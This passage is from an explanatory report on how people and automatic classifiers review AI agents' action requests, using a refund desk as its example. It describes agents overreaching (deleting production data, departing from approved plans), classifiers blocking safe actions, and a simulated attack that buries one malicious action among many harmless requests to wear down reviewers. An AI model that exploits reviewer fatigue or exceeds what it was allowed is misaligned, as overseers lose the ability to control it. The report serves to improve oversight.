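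Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would explain the drop, but so might a difference between testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

With so many testers, chance alone could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. It is less clear how well the result applies to real work. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and a developer who could lose a week's work might read more closely. But people also tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. It also did not report how often the testers or the automatic reviewer refused safe commands, so the results don't show whether a higher catch rate came from better judgment or from refusing more commands overall.

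Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't work, but pointed out that the automatic reviewer still missed 11%. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Someone checking one important change is likely to review it more carefully than someone answering a fiftieth prompt.

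The study is good evidence that people usually approve a bad request that turns up among many routine ones. It doesn't show what share of errors a refund clerk would catch, because the clerk has four minutes per case and knows that the agent was unsure. But the shop shouldn't assume that its clerks do much better. The 200 doubtful refunds in a day contain 34 errors, which would cost $2,040, and reviewing all 200 costs $600. The reviews pay for themselves only if clerks catch more than 29% of the errors. If they caught 13.6%, the shop would spend $600 to save about $277.

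### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate could also be high because most requests are harmless. If 3% of requests were bad, a reviewer who caught every bad one would still approve 97%.

An approval rate is more useful when the company knows roughly how many requests are wrong. If a share e of the requests is wrong and the reviewer refuses a share r, then

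catch rate ≤ r / e

At the refund desk, 34 of every 200 escalated refunds (17%) are wrong. A clerk who approves 97% of escalated refunds refuses 6 of the 200, so even if every refusal is correct, she catches only 6 of the 34 errors, or 18%.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People sometimes reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as preferring a different approach, so this rate doesn't show that they are better at finding dangerous steps in plans than in single commands.

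Many users stop reviewing altogether. By June 2026, 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Zhong and colleagues found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reported cases of agents misusing files, and in 80 of those the actions had run on automatic approval. Some users had accepted that risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

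Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used the automatic reviewer. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer.

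This comparison covers real work, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in their tasks and habits. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. For example, if each mode had 10,000 sessions and 6 of them did serious harm, the modes would be equally safe. But if the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%. The result is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence.

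### Checking without finding the fault

People can also miss a fault while working hard to find one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks to do with a coding agent, and warned them in the instructions that passing the automatic tests did not guarantee correct code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that these tests did not reveal.

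The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In most cases they went beyond the required tests, but their checks often failed to expose the problem.

| How far the programmers got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden fault | 71 |
| Made at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
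| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two faults without such a targeted check. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The programmers' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The shop therefore can't use clerks' confidence to estimate how often they catch mistakes.

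An obvious failure seemed to make programmers more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

Developers also take shortcuts when they review an agent's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, conducted in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they often skimmed it or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some put the most trust in the agent on work they didn't understand well. One had released a feature in Go, a programming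 language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said every line of the code "looked legit". But another developer read and approved every line of software that colleagues would depend on.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its permission requests carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

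Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the rest). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. All of these answers are self-reported. So are those in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, where 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

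### Repeated warnings and rare errors

Research that predates AI agents offers two explanations for this kind of inattention. The first is *habituation*, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell in which people tended to accept consent dialogs without much thought when they resembled familiar ones. An approval request that looks the same for a $15 refund and a $900 one encourages the same reaction.

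The other is the *prevalence effect*, which psychologists found in image searches. The rarer a target is, the more often people miss it when it appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets in laboratory searches where at most 10% of images contain one.

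Reviewing approval requests differs from searching X-ray images, but people doing either task learn to expect that nothing is wrong. This may partly explain why studies of approval get such different results. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Even when they saw only a bare description of the action, the volunteers refused 45% of the bad ones, more than three times the share in Anthropic's study. The two studies differ in many other ways, but a test in which half the requests are bad will probably overstate how well people do when bad requests are rare.

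Attackers can exploit a heavy volume of requests, so the shop should treat it as a security problem as well as a nuisance.

### Fewer requests

Asking less often to reduce approval fatigue may not improve review enough on its own. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and the rate fell after that. Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, shorter sessions would only bring the rate back to about 17%.

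Yan's experiment with the simulated travel day is not encouraging either. Screening by an automatic reviewer raised the share of requests that overreached from 7 of 18 to 7 of 10. If people missed overreach mainly because it was rare, those with the shorter list should have caught more of it, but they caught slightly less. The sessions may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

Sending fewer approval requests still saves time and gives people less reason to switch off the checks. To catch a larger share of bad requests, the shop also has to change what clerks see and who reviews the requests.

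### Approving a plan

A person who approves a plan makes one considered decision instead of dozens of quick ones, but the agent may then depart from the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, who often treated the plan as an accurate account of the agent's work and judged the work by how good the plan looked.

Approving a plan is therefore safest when the gate enforces it. Suppose the shop learns that a batch of 40 kettles had faulty lids. The manager could approve a plan to refund each buyer up to $60 on the card they used. The gate would then release only one refund per order from that batch, within that limit and to the original card. Anything else would go through the usual checks. Reviewing the plan might take the manager 15 minutes, while 40 separate reviews would take clerks 160 minutes.

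This works because the refunds have the same justification. A plan to "resolve today's complaints" would leave the gate nothing definite to enforce.

### Evidence, knowledge and time

Hossain and colleagues tested how much reviewers improve when they get more evidence. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the full invoice records. Reviewers can see the problem only if they know the original instruction and how the agent made the file.

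Each of four groups of 20 people saw a different version of the request.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

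Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Organising the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the groups were so small that the true effect could be anywhere from a 20-point drop in bad approvals to a 4-point rise. Organising them this way didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where both fuller versions led to 7 bad approvals out of 30. Reviewers with more evidence also refused slightly more good actions, a drawback the shop would have to take into account.

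Reviewers need to understand the evidence as well. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The shop should therefore send a disputed sofa to someone who knows furniture, even if another clerk has worked with the agent longer.

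The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is probably the time they spent fixing the code. Forcing people to slow down may not help by itself. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an earlier experiment in which a compulsory delay before answering did not remove the prevalence effect. A clerk needs enough time to open the photograph and compare it with the order, but a timer that greys out the "approve" button doesn't make her do so.

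Feedback may be more useful. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. In the second round, their checks exposed more faults and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement could have come from practice. A refund clerk rarely gets feedback on her approvals.

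### Seeded cases at airports

Airports have the same problem, since a security officer may never see a real bomb. Many of them use a system called *threat image projection*, which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe:

1. The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag.
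2. The officer examines the image and either reports a threat or clears the bag.
3. If the officer finds the inserted threat, the system immediately explains that it was a test.
4. The system records the share of inserted threats that each officer finds.
5. At many airports, under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

Officers at one European airport found 88% of the inserted threats on average. That is far better than Anthropic's testers did, but the officers have training for this one task, regular feedback and a reason to care about their score.

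Seeded cases may also improve performance on real ones. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T, raising the overall share to 25%, and showed the students the answer after each extra image. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed rare.

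The benefit of seeding depended on how closely the seeded targets resembled the ones students were searching for. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the seeded images and showed little sign of improvement on a letter that never appeared there. Seeding without feedback also improved accuracy, but adding feedback improved it further.

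Other results are less favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeded cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also led to more false alarms.

Seeded cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the airport's test images. Of these, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but 8% of the images of bags. An officer who learns to recognise the fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons, so the 88% may be too high.

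### Seeded cases at the refund desk

The shop can base its seeded cases on the 21 mistakes that clerks found before the launch, changing the names, order numbers and photographs. The cases should include the different kinds of mistake in roughly their real proportions, plus a few rare, expensive ones such as forged claims for sofas. Clerks should know that seeded cases exist but not which ones they are. After a clerk answers a seeded case, the system should show that it was a test and what was wrong with it. The gate must block payment on any test that a clerk approves, and the shop must keep the tests out of its calibration table.

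The number of cases depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If h is the true catch rate and m is the margin of error, the shop needs about

n = 1.96² × h × (1 − h) / m²

seeded cases, where 1.96 is the factor for 95% confidence. The result is largest when h is 50%. For a margin of ten percentage points, that gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96.

| True catch rate | Cases for a 10-point margin | Cases for a 5-point margin |
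|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 45 | 181 |
| 50% | 96 | 384 |
| 88% | 41 | 162 |

The shop doesn't know its catch rate in advance, so it should plan for 96 test reviews, which will cost $288 at $3 each. If it mixes ten a day into the 200 real reviews, it will have its estimate in about two working weeks.

If the clerks catch 48 of the 96, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which is above the 29% at which reviewing all the doubtful refunds pays for itself. If the shop had stopped after 20 cases and the clerks had caught 10, the range would have been about 28% to 72%, and the shop couldn't have been sure that the reviews were worth their cost.

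The 96 cases measure the desk as a whole. To compare four clerks with the same precision, the shop would need 96 cases per clerk, which would take nearly eight working weeks at ten a day. Testing for fatigue takes similar numbers at the start and end of a shift. The formula also assumes that the cases are drawn independently from the mistakes the agent really makes, so 96 versions of the same blurred kettle would measure only how well clerks deal with blurred kettles.

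## Fitting requests to the reviewers available

With a 95% threshold, the agent escalates 200 of the day's 1,000 refunds, or 25 an hour. A clerk who takes four minutes per review can answer only 15 an hour. The shop therefore needs a second clerk, fewer requests, or a way to decide which ones to leave unreviewed.

### How long a request waits

Requests don't arrive at even intervals, so a queue forms even when the clerk has enough time for all of them on average. In the simplest model of a queue with one clerk, the average time to an answer, in hours, is

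1 / (15 − requests per hour)

| Requests per hour | Escalation rate | Share of the clerk's time in use | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 6.0% | 50% | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 9.6% | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 13.5 | 10.8% | 90% | 40 minutes |
| 14.25 | 11.4% | 95% | 80 minutes |

Going from 12 to 14.25 requests an hour adds only 18 requests to an eight-hour day, but customers wait four times as long.

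The model assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, that the clerk takes them in order, and that most reviews are short while a few are long (an exponential distribution). Real complaints come in bursts, for example after a van breaks down, which makes waits longer. The formula also gives a long-run average. At 14.25 requests an hour, the queue would need days of continuous work to settle at 80 minutes, so a desk that starts each morning with an empty queue will usually have shorter waits.

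Review times matter as well as arrivals. *Queue & AI* (2026) breaks the average wait before a review starts into three factors: congestion, variability and the average length of a review. If ρ is the share of the clerk's time in use and v is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average, the wait is

ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v²) / 2 × average review time

At 12 requests an hour, the first factor is 4. In the simple model v is 1, so the wait is 16 minutes, and the four-minute review brings the total to 20. If every review took exactly four minutes, the total would fall to 12 minutes. If nine reviews in ten took two minutes and the tenth took 22, the average review would still take four minutes, but the total would rise to 30. The shop can shorten the main queue by sending slow cases, such as disputed sofas, to a different clerk.

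At 15 requests an hour or more, the queue keeps growing. At 25 an hour, a single clerk falls behind by 10 every hour and ends the day with 80 unanswered requests, more than five hours of work. She may also hide the problem by hurrying. If she spent two minutes on each request, customers would get an answer in 12 minutes on average and the queue would look fine, but the catch rate would probably fall. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a study of patent examiners who were given less time for each application after a promotion. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

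At 25 requests an hour, two clerks sharing one queue would answer each request in 13 minutes on average, and three clerks would take five minutes. Two clerks with separate queues would take 24 minutes, because one can sit idle while the other has a backlog. Even the ten seeded cases a day raise the average for two clerks sharing a queue from 13 minutes to 17. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into agent software, uses the same kind of queue and concludes that a company can't set its escalation rule separately from its staffing.

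### Choosing which cases to review

When there isn't time for every request, the clerks should start with the reviews that prevent the largest expected loss:

(1 − p) × catch rate × error cost

Suppose five requests are waiting and the desk closes in eight minutes, which leaves time for two reviews.

| Request | Trust estimate | Catch rate | Error cost | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
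| Refund a $400 coffee machine | 80% | 50% | $400 | $40.00 |
| Refund a $60 kettle | 80% | 50% | $60 | $6.00 |
| Refund a $60 toaster, unreadable photo | 65% | 20% | $60 | $4.20 |
| Refund a $25 lamp | 70% | 50% | $25 | $3.75 |
| Add a $20 voucher | 98% | 50% | $20 | $0.20 |

The clerk should review the requests for the coffee machine and the kettle, which would prevent a loss of $46 on average. Reviewing the two requests with the lowest trust estimates, the toaster and the lamp, would prevent $7.95. Reviewing the toaster request would prevent little loss because she can see no more in the photograph than the agent could. If some reviews take longer than others, the shop should divide the average loss each review prevents by the minutes it takes.

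The three remaining requests each need a different answer. The toaster request can wait until morning while the agent asks the customer for a clearer photograph. If the new photograph raised the catch rate to 50%, the review would prevent $10.50 in losses and rank above the kettle request.

The system should refuse the voucher, which nobody asked for. *SARC* applies the same rule to every request that no one can review in time, on the grounds that approval by default would remove the human check when the load is highest.

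Refusal is too strict for the lamp claim. Paying without a review costs $7.50 on average, while holding the claim until morning costs $8.75 ($3 for the review, $2 for the delay and $3.75 for errors the clerk misses). The agent can pay without a review, within limits such as one unreviewed refund per customer and $100 a day in total, so that nobody gains much by claiming at closing time. It should never take an action without review if a standing rule reserves that action for a person.

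A company can also adjust the threshold continuously as the queue changes. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a fixed team of reviewers and prove that the longer the backlog, the riskier a case should be before the system escalates it. Each review takes the reviewer's time and delays later requests. Suppose 30 more refunds will join the queue before it next empties. One extra four-minute review then adds two hours to those customers' combined wait. If an hour of a customer's waiting costs the shop $1, the delay adds $2 to the cost of the review, bringing it to $5, and the threshold falls from 95% to about 92%.

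Wang and Rachev show that when the agent becomes less reliable, the system should instead escalate more, provided the extra errors do more harm than the extra congestion.

The model does not include reviewer errors or people who try to exploit the system. At a refund desk, a fraudster could submit a hundred doubtful claims, which would lengthen the queue and so lower the threshold for paying all of them without review. The shop should set a minimum threshold and, during a sudden surge, hold claims instead of paying them.

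No adjustment helps if the company considers more reviews essential than its reviewers can handle. Wang and Rachev prove that every policy then either breaks the safety limit or lets the queue grow without end, so the company has to add reviewers or accept less work. A manager who insists that a person review all 25 doubtful refunds an hour can't run the desk with one clerk.

Some evidence, from one comparison at one setting, suggests that choosing which cases people review works better than spreading their attention evenly. Jarmak cites the comparison, a 2025 test of ways to detect covert misbehaviour by agents. Sending selected cases to people detected about 15% more misbehaviour than having people oversee everything, at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

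### When more requests make review worse

The queue formula treats the hundredth review of the day as equal in quality to the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens if later reviews are worse. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 as dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should never run. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the system escalated actions that scored above a cutoff.

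The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%:

catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C))

With C at 25, the reviewer's catch rate for dangerous actions is 60% by the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward. Turan then varied the cutoff to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions run.

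| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that ran at that rate | Dangerous actions that ran when everything was escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions run without review if the system escalates too little, but escalating too much tires the reviewer with harmless requests, and the reviewer then approves dangerous ones.

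This pattern follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. The percentages mean little outside the simulation, because the actions were unusually hard and one person labelled them. Three versions of a language model, prompted to act as different reviewers, agreed only moderately when they labelled the same actions. Anthropic's paid testers showed that real reviewers also don't start out perfect.

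The order of requests matters more than the simulation's main result suggests. Under Turan's formula, a review can weaken only the reviews that come after it. If the reviewer could work through the whole day's requests from riskiest to safest, adding safer ones at the end would never let more danger through. The damage comes from harmless requests reviewed before a dangerous one. Requests arrive throughout the day, so a live desk can sort only those already waiting.

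An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Turan simulated someone hiding one malicious action behind harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to get the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker sent about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time. A lower escalation rate therefore forces the attacker to send more harmless actions but doesn't prevent the attack.

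### An automatic reviewer as the first tier

An automatic reviewer doesn't tire, and it can check requests before they reach a clerk. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which by November 2026 was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

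1. Actions that only read, such as searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that lets any Python program run.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them later in the project's change history.
3. A separate model, called the classifier, checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

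According to Anthropic's settings guide, rules that forbid an action or explicitly require a person's approval apply before the classifier does, so a company can still reserve particular actions for people.

In its first stage, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' real tool calls, real cases of overreach, and artificial attempts to leak data.

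| | Safe actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Artificial leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the needless blocks but also lets through more than twice as much overreach. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also removes tool results, because they may contain an attacker's instructions. But without those results, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. A refund desk couldn't copy this design directly, because its users are customers, whose messages may be part of a fraud. Its automatic reviewer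 would have to rely on the shop's rules and order records.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user, or ends the session if it is running unattended. A person therefore hears about repeated blocks, but not about each doubtful action, and never about the actions the classifier wrongly allowed.

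Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic's own comparison with paid testers also favoured the classifier by a wide margin.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that an action was dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The shop uses standing rules to handle the difference between likely and actual consent.

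Unclear instructions make such mistakes much more common. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that left the target or the acceptable risk vague. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. One reason was that the classifier never checks file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately difficult tasks. They ran the test in or before April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

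A classifier that reads only the command can also misjudge its effects, because "make clean" can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep or discard them.

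Of 682 programming tasks with a hidden danger, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step and 6.7% did with Caper. The rate was 14.8% for a version of auto mode's design that used another company's model as the classifier, but that test ran in different agent software. When Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier with Caper in that software, the rate fell to 10.0%.

They also tested pairs of tasks with identical commands, one dangerous and one harmless. Caper's model wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the report of effects and 1.0% with it. Like the clerks, the automatic reviewer needed better evidence more than stricter instructions. Anthropic's classifier also improved after the company gave it more information about each project, such as whether its code was public. Its miss rate in attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

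Other critics object to having a model check a model. *SARC* argues that such a check slows the agent and has the same unpredictability it is supposed to control, so ordinary code should do the checking wherever it can. Naito argues that an accountable person who approves something because an unverified model approved it is only certifying what nobody has reviewed. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, add that automatic checks can weaken the human review that follows, because a busy reviewer looks at the list of passed checks instead of the work. They argue this from reviewers' limited time and attention and offer no experiment.

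These objections are strongest when the company hasn't measured the automatic reviewer's errors. Suppose the shop has measured them and found that the reviewer flags 28 of the day's 34 wrong refunds and 17 of the 166 correct ones. The clerks catch half the errors they see, and wrongly refusing a customer costs $30.

| Who decides | Reviews | Wrong refunds paid | Correct refunds refused | Daily cost |
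|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks review all 200 | 200 | 17 | 0 | $1,620 |
| A clerk reviews the 45 flagged refunds | 45 | 20 | 0 | $1,335 |
| The automatic reviewer's refusals are final | 0 | 6 | 17 | $870 |

With the first tier reducing the queue to 45 requests a day, one clerk can answer each in about six and a half minutes on average. But a clerk who misses half the errors releases 14 wrong refunds that the automatic reviewer had correctly stopped. Her review is worth having only if she catches at least 78% of the flagged errors. The shop could show her the reason for each flag and use seeded cases to test whether she reaches that level. If she doesn't, it could let the automatic reviewer's refusals stand and have her review only those that customers appeal.

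This calculation uses average costs, so it doesn't apply to a rare action that could do great damage. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and some of its customers still do that review. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns auto mode off and checks every tool call when he works on production systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but still approves each code review the agent sends to colleagues.

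### Batches, plans and limits on agents

The shop can also change how requests reach the clerks.

| Method | Effect on the clerks' work | Main risk | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching | The same reviews, in a better order | Longer waits, and several errors approved with one click | Doubtful refunds that can wait a few hours |
| Approving a plan | One review replaces many | The agent departs from the plan | Refunds with one shared cause, if the gate enforces the plan |
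| Limiting agents or open requests | Fewer requests arrive | Unfinished work waits somewhere else | Days when no extra clerk is available |

Batching lets a clerk rank a few hours' requests together and review the most important ones while she is fresh. But if she works through the queue at noon and 4 p.m., some customers wait four hours or longer before she starts. She should also decide each request in a batch separately. Among 40 doubtful refunds, about seven are wrong, and a single approval for the whole batch would pay those seven too.

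Romanchuk and Bondar propose making someone responsible for a whole batch or system when there are too many decisions for anyone to understand each one. At the refund desk, the manager could check a random 10 of the 40 refunds and release the rest only if all 10 were right. The sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one of the seven errors, although the manager would still have to recognise it. Sampling works better for confirming that a batch is clean than for finding every error in a bad one.

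An approved plan reduces the load more, but the agent can also help by planning better. *SARC* suggests telling the agent the rules in advance so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. If this halved the refund desk's 25 requests an hour, one clerk could answer each in 24 minutes on average. The gate would still have to enforce the rules, since the agent might misjudge when one applies.

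Limiting the number of agents addresses the cause of the overload. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists among the dangers of running many agents together that oversight can become saturated before people can intervene. Suppose each agent sends five requests an hour and keeps working while it waits. With two agents, one clerk answers each request in 12 minutes on average, but a third agent raises the load to 15 requests an hour, and the queue never settles. If agents stop until they get an answer, the queue can't grow longer than the number of agents, but the shortage of reviewers leaves agents idle.

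The refund desk needs a limit on open approval requests, because customers keep writing while the clerk is busy. With at most 20 open, one clerk can clear the queue in about 80 minutes. When the queue is full, the agent can still pay refunds that need no approval and tell the other customers that an answer will take until the next day.

Hiring more clerks also works, but only while they can keep up with the requests. Naito calculates that if reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once delays the overload by 2.6 years. Naito's examples are patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit material and AI makes submitting easier. A shop has more control, because it decides how many agents to run and what they may propose.

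## Granting and withdrawing autonomy

The shop can also cut requests by letting the agent make some kinds of decision alone. If clerks have already reviewed enough cases, the shop can use them to judge which kinds are ready.

### What a clean record proves

A clerk currently approves every refund on a second-hand phone, because the agent had no record with phones when the shop began selling them. Phones make up 2% of refunds, or 20 a day. Suppose clerks have reviewed n of these and found no mistakes. If the agent's true error rate is e, the chance of a clean run that long is (1 − e)^n. The shop can be 95% confident that e is below the value that solves

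(1 − e)^n = 0.05

which is about 3/n. It takes 59 clean cases to show an error rate under 5% and 299 to show one under 1%, or roughly 60 and 300.

With a $3 review and a $60 error, the agent should pay without asking when its error rate is below 5%. Sixty clean phone refunds, or three days' worth, would therefore be enough. For other costs, the number of clean cases the shop needs is about

3 × error cost / review cost

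A wrong refund on a coffee machine costs $400, so the agent needs a record of 400 cases before it can issue those refunds without approval. A mistake in the email that warns 300 buyers of a fault costs $6,000, so the agent needs 6,000 cases, which would take 3,000 years at two emails a year. The agent's record alone therefore can't justify autonomy for actions that are rare and expensive to get wrong.

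Each error lengthens the record that the shop needs.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show under 5% | Cases needed to show under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

One error in 60 cases raises the upper limit on the agent's error rate from 5% to almost 8%, but it doesn't show that the agent is bad. An agent with a 1% error rate has a 55% chance of completing 60 cases without a mistake, and a 76% chance of making at most one mistake in 93.

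The shop should choose a row of the table before it starts counting. If it restarts the count after every error until it gets 60 clean cases in a row, a poor agent will pass eventually. The refunds that the agent rates at 95% to 97% are wrong 8% of the time, and there are about 100 of them a day. At that rate, a clean run of 60 would take about 1,850 refunds on average, or less than four working weeks.

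A clean record can also mean that clerks missed the errors. If they catch a share h of the mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3/(h × n). With 60 clean cases, that limit is 10% if clerks catch half the mistakes and about 37% if they catch 13.6%. The shop can use seeded cases to estimate h. The clean record is still a good reason to stop those reviews, because reviews that find nothing in 60 cases probably aren't saving $3 each. But it isn't evidence that the agent is accurate, and the shop may need a better review instead of none.

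Each type of action needs its own record. A clean run of 300 mixed refunds would include only about six phone refunds, too few to rule out a 39% error rate on phones. But keeping separate records for 50 products would take 3,000 reviews and cost $9,000, so it makes more sense to group refunds by what the agent has to get right, such as reading a photograph or matching a serial number.

### Checking what nobody approved

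Once the agent pays phone refunds alone, clerks stop seeing them. They already don't see the 800 refunds a day that the agent rates at 98% or more. About eight of those 800 are wrong, and the shop might not notice if the number rose to 40. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the refunds that the agent didn't escalate.

A workable plan for the refund desk would be:

1. Each evening, the gate picks 20 of the day's 800 unescalated refunds at random. The agent has no way of knowing which ones.
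2. An experienced clerk checks them the next morning, which takes 80 minutes and costs $60. These checks stay out of the live queue, where two clerks already face about 26 requests an hour and can answer 30.
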